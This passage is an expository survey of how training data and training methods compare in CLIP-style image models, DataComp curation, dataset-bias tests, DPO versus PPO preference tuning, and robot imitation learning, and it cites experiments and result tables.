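If extrapolated, the formula implies that this kind of filter would stop helping at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, where it would be best to keep all the text. That is far more compute than in the training runs used to derive the formula, and the researchers warn that the trend may bend as the percentage of text kept approaches 100. The formula assumes that developers increase the model size and the amount of text together. When the researchers trained a model of fixed size on more and more text, the best filter loosened much more slowly.

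## Data and methods in vision, preference tuning and robot imitation

Image models, language models tuned on human preferences, and robots that copy demonstrations also learn from fixed datasets. In vision and preference tuning, researchers have run controlled comparisons of data and method. In robot imitation, the clearest results come from comparing different kinds of data.

### Why CLIP copes with unfamiliar images

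CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million images and their captions. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training with a contrastive loss makes these lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the class name that matches it best. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by a similar procedure, but CLIP loses about 6.

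CLIP differed from earlier models in its data, its loss and its use of language, so any of these could explain the result. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested them separately. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the unfamiliar tests too, so they corrected for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on the unfamiliar test − accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score

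If ImageNet-trained models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on an unfamiliar test, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on that test has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of language on robustness by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the images and this text with CLIP's method, and another on the same images with their class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

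They also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP does become robust. They took a model trained on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unfamiliar tests, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, so its effective robustness was similar. Other contrastive losses gave little or no robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. Earlier work had already shown that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, which rules out dataset size as the explanation.

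The training method affected accuracy much more than robustness. On the same ImageNet images, the model trained on class labels scored 48.7% and the one trained on captions scored 31.5%. Fang and colleagues argue that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse, but they compared whole datasets and didn't vary diversity on its own.

### A contest with fixed training code

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, set up the contest that DataComp-LM later copied for text. Entrants choose training data, and the organisers' code trains a CLIP model on it with a fixed amount of compute. The model then takes 38 tests without further training. In the main track, entrants select from a pool of image-caption pairs, which ranges from 12.8 million pairs at the smallest scale to 12.8 billion at the largest. These are some of the organisers' own results, in per cent:

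| How they chose the pairs | Smallest: ImageNet | Smallest: 38 tests | Largest: ImageNet | Largest: 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.5 | 13.2 | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| Filter from LAION-2B, an older dataset | 3.1 | 13.3 | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| Best 30% by match between image and caption | 5.1 | 17.3 | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| Best 30%, if also similar to ImageNet images | 3.9 | 14.4 | 79.2 | 66.3 |

Also requiring similarity to ImageNet gave the best results at the largest scale but not at the smallest, where it left only 1.4 million pairs. Random subsets always did worse than the whole pool, so the benefit came from which pairs the filter kept, not from having fewer pairs.

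A model trained on DataComp-1B, the winning selection, scored 79.2% on ImageNet. The same model trained on LAION-2B with the same compute scored 73.1%, and a larger one with nine times the compute reached 78.5%, so the better dataset improved accuracy on this test at least as much as a ninefold increase in compute. Some of that gain is specific to ImageNet, because the filter selects images that resemble ImageNet's. Compared with no filter, it added 6.9 points on ImageNet and 4.2 on average. LAION's filter did slightly better on tests that match images with captions. The selection also used an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matched its caption, so the better dataset depended on an earlier algorithm and the data used to train it.

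DataComp used only one training method, so it couldn't show how much a better method would add. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions, on three datasets of 1.4 billion pairs. CLIP did better with little compute, but MaMMUT overtook it somewhere between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs on all three datasets. The better method therefore depended on scale but not on the data. At about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the paper's fitted curves predict 81.6% on ImageNet for MaMMUT and 79.6% for CLIP. That 2-point lead is a third of the difference between DataComp-1B and LAION-2B.

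Researchers have since extended the fixed-recipe design to models that answer questions about images. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI tested its own pipeline, which removes duplicates, filters, rebalances and adds synthetic examples. With the same architecture, recipe and compute, a 2-billion-parameter model gained an average of 11.7 points across 20 tests. Scores rose by 15.4 points on the 11 tests whose formats the company had used to guide the curation, and by 7.2 points on the other nine. The 7.2-point gain is still large, and it is the better guide to what a user with a different task could expect.

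Smaller datasets can produce more uneven results. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) describes a contest entry that fine-tuned a model on 1,000 selected examples. The model's score rose from 56.8% to 74.5% on one benchmark but fell by about two points on three others. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) includes DataComp's smallest pool in a benchmark for AI agents that select training data.

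### The same images with and without captions

Fang and colleagues asked only about robustness, so language might still help with other skills. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, a method that uses images alone, on the same 10 million images with the same network architecture. A simple classifier on top of each scored almost the same on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO) and on ImageNetV2 (53.0% and 53.5%). CLIP was much better at telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%). Captions often include the car's name, which may be why they help. CLIP also scored 7.5 points higher when the researchers connected each network to a language model and asked questions about text in images.

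Better-chosen images can make up for missing captions. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINOv2, a later version of DINO, on the same 2 billion web images. They then retrained DINOv2 on only the images that contain text. Every model below has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion examples, with images repeated in the filtered runs. The scores are for answering questions about images.

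| Method | Training images | Text and charts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| DINOv2 | All | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| DINOv2 | The 50.3% that contain text | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| DINOv2 | The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 40.4 | 53.7 |

On text and charts, CLIP's method raises the score by 9.3 points and the strictest filter raises it by 13.6. The table has no CLIP model trained on the filtered images, so we can't tell whether the two gains would add together. The filter also discards nearly 99% of the images, and the score on general questions falls by about 2 points.

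The method's benefit also depended on model size. With all the images, DINOv2 overtook CLIP at 5 billion parameters, because CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion. DINOv2 improved with size when Fan and colleagues trained it on the web images but not when they trained it on ImageNet, so someone who had used only ImageNet would have missed the method's main advantage.

### Telling datasets apart

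Torralba and Efros introduced a test of dataset bias in 2011. They trained a classifier to identify which of 12 image datasets a picture came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier would perform no better than chance, but it did much better. They also found that models trained on one dataset did poorly on others.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with datasets built to be large and varied. Trained on a million images from each of three datasets (YFCC, CC and DataComp), a network identified the correct source for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they drew several "datasets" at random from a single one. The network could then only memorise its training images, as expected when there is no real difference between the datasets.

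Liu and He thought the network was partly recognising what the images show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that it mostly detects image resolution. The datasets contain images of different sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces. Trained networks assigned 75 to 83% of meaningless 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common. Networks trained only on the distortions from resizing identified the source dataset more accurately than networks trained on the images themselves.

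Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped images by content, using DINOv2 features and no dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets 47% of the time. They describe this as close to chance, but it is well above the 33% expected by chance. Grouping also finds only the most prominent differences, so the datasets may differ in content more than this result suggests. In Liu and He's study, twenty experts identified an image's dataset correctly 45.4% of the time.

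A classifier's success therefore shows that datasets differ, but not that the difference matters for training. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from six, and accuracy fell below 80% only in the four combinations that included both DataComp and LAION. Although these two are hard to tell apart, Gadre and colleagues' CLIP model scored six points higher on ImageNet when trained on DataComp-1B than on LAION-2B. Torralba and Efros's other test, training on one dataset and testing on another, is more useful for choosing training data.

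### Preference data and the method that uses it

After pretraining, developers often tune a language model on recorded choices. Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a mark for the better one, which comes from a person or another model. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on these records alone, so it is an offline method. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, it minimises

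−log σ( β log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model it started from, β controls how close π stays to π₀, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

To use PPO, an online reinforcement learning method, developers first train a reward model to predict the recorded human choices. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. PPO needs no new human choices, but it learns from responses that aren't in the dataset.

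In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter model. They limited each dataset to about 61,000 records (Chatbot Arena has only about 20,000). The starting model averaged 56.8 across all test categories and 45.1 on coding.

| Preference data | Average: DPO | Average: PPO | Coding: DPO | Coding: PPO |
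|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

The dataset accounts for 96% of the variance in the averages and the method for 3%. Without the best and worst datasets, the dataset's share is still 91%. But PPO was better at coding, safety and reasoning and worse at truthfulness, and these differences cancel out in the averages. For coding alone, the dataset accounts for 43% of the variance, the method for 37% and their interaction for 20%.

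Ivison and colleagues also trained models with DPO on 14 datasets, including larger versions of these. Dataset size mattered little, as HelpSteer, with about 9,000 records, gave an average score of 58.0, and HH-RLHF, with about 159,000, gave 58.1. How the preferred response was chosen mattered more. UltraFeedback includes separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, and choosing the better response by the average of these ratings gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for a single overall rating of the same responses.

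Changing the reward model and the prompts had smaller effects. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because mathematics scores improved. Adding mathematics and coding prompts then lowered the average to 62.4. But on Llama 3, a newer base model, the same prompt change lowered it from 65.8 to 58.9.

Ivison and colleagues therefore rank preference data first, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. They compared the spread in results across 14 datasets, some of which made the model worse, with the gap between two algorithms. A developer who already uses UltraFeedback with DPO would gain 1.2 points from switching to PPO but nothing from switching to any of the other 13 datasets.

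### Why DPO needs wider coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain PPO's advantage through coverage. They assume that the starting model wrote the recorded responses, so the data cover a response well if that model was likely to write it. Suppose it writes response A or B with equal probability and never writes C. People's choices imply that A should be twice as likely as B. These two policies then have exactly the same DPO loss:

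| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Policy 2 | 20% | 10% | 70% |

DPO uses only the ratio of A to B, which is 2 in both cases, so the data doesn't prevent the trained model from writing C most of the time. Song and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if DPO learns the rewards of A and B almost exactly, not just the difference between them.

PPO has a protection that DPO lacks. While it trains, the model writes its own responses and pays a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

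penalty = β × average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over the model's own responses

If the model began to write C, the penalty would be infinite, because π₀ is zero there. DPO never generates a response, so it can't notice the drift. (A real language model gives every response some tiny probability, which makes the penalty very large instead of infinite.)

The guarantee for DPO requires global coverage, meaning that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the starting model does. This resembles all-policy concentrability. For PPO, the condition has to hold only for policies close to the starting model, provided the reward model's scores are bounded. This weaker condition can still be hard to meet, because a policy that is close on average may make some responses far more likely than the starting model does.

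This theory suggests a repair that needs no new labels. Song and colleagues' HyPO adds the penalty to DPO and measures it on responses the model writes during training. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, it raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the drift by about 30%, though PPO still did better. HyPO changes the algorithm, but it works by giving the learner new, unlabelled data, so the result doesn't clearly support either side of the debate.

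Moving probability away from the recorded responses can also be useful. Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for responses A, B and C, and people prefer B to A. If the model's internal features place B halfway between A and C, training moves the model past B towards C. The probabilities might become 9%, 24% and 67%. B becomes less likely even though people preferred it, which matches a puzzling pattern that researchers had seen in DPO. This shift helps if C really is better, but the data can't establish that.

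### Robots in new rooms

Robot imitation, like image recognition, has trouble with unfamiliar inputs. A robot that learned to pour water in one kitchen may fail in another. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measures how success in new places depends on the number of environments, objects and demonstrations in the training data. Performance follows roughly a power law in the number of environments and objects, so each doubling has about the same proportional effect. For example, if doubling the number of kitchens cut failures by 30%, doubling it again would cut the remaining failures by about 30%.

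Extra demonstrations in the same environment or with the same object soon stopped helping. A team that can record 1,000 demonstrations would therefore probably do better with 50 in each of 20 kitchens than with 500 in each of two. Using this approach, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies for two tasks that succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects.

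Variety in how people perform the task is less clearly useful. In the can-moving experiment by Mandlekar and colleagues, no algorithm did better with demonstrations from six people than with a smaller set from one skilled person. Some of the six people were less skilled, so quality fell as variety rose. Sirigiri and colleagues used only successful demonstrations and still found that choosing the most diverse ones didn't always help. A robot has to work in whatever kitchen it is put in, but it needs only one good way to pick up a can, and showing it several may just make the demonstrations harder to copy.

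### When data dominate and when the method does

Data most clearly matter more than the method when the competing methods are mature and share an objective. Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's loss with a newer one and, separately, gave it a pretrained text network. Each change shifted its average score on questions about images by less than a point. DPO and PPO also share an objective and start from a model that already works, so neither can fail as completely as CQL did on the hammering task. The methods compared in offline reinforcement learning differ much more, which is one reason the choice of method outweighs the data more often there.

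Changing the objective has larger effects, but only on some skills. Trained on the same images, CLIP and DINO recognised general categories equally well but differed by 20 points on cars. A benchmark that averages many skills therefore tends to understate how much the method matters, as the preference-tuning average did for coding.

On tests far from the training data, either better data or a better algorithm can help more, depending on what is unfamiliar. When the inputs are new, as with ImageNetV2 or a new kitchen, broader data have helped most, and changing CLIP's loss or supervision did not make it more robust. When the model's own actions take it outside the data, the algorithm can help by discouraging it from moving too far away, as pessimism does in offline reinforcement learning and the penalty does in PPO. Image classifiers don't have this second problem because their predictions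 don't affect which image comes next.

A robot trained on demonstrations may enter a kitchen it has never seen, and a small mistake may then put its arm in a position that nobody demonstrated. Demonstrations from more kitchens should help with the first problem, and a method such as ACT, which commits to several actions at a time, should help with the second. An experiment that varied both the number of kitchens and the algorithm would show how much each contributes.
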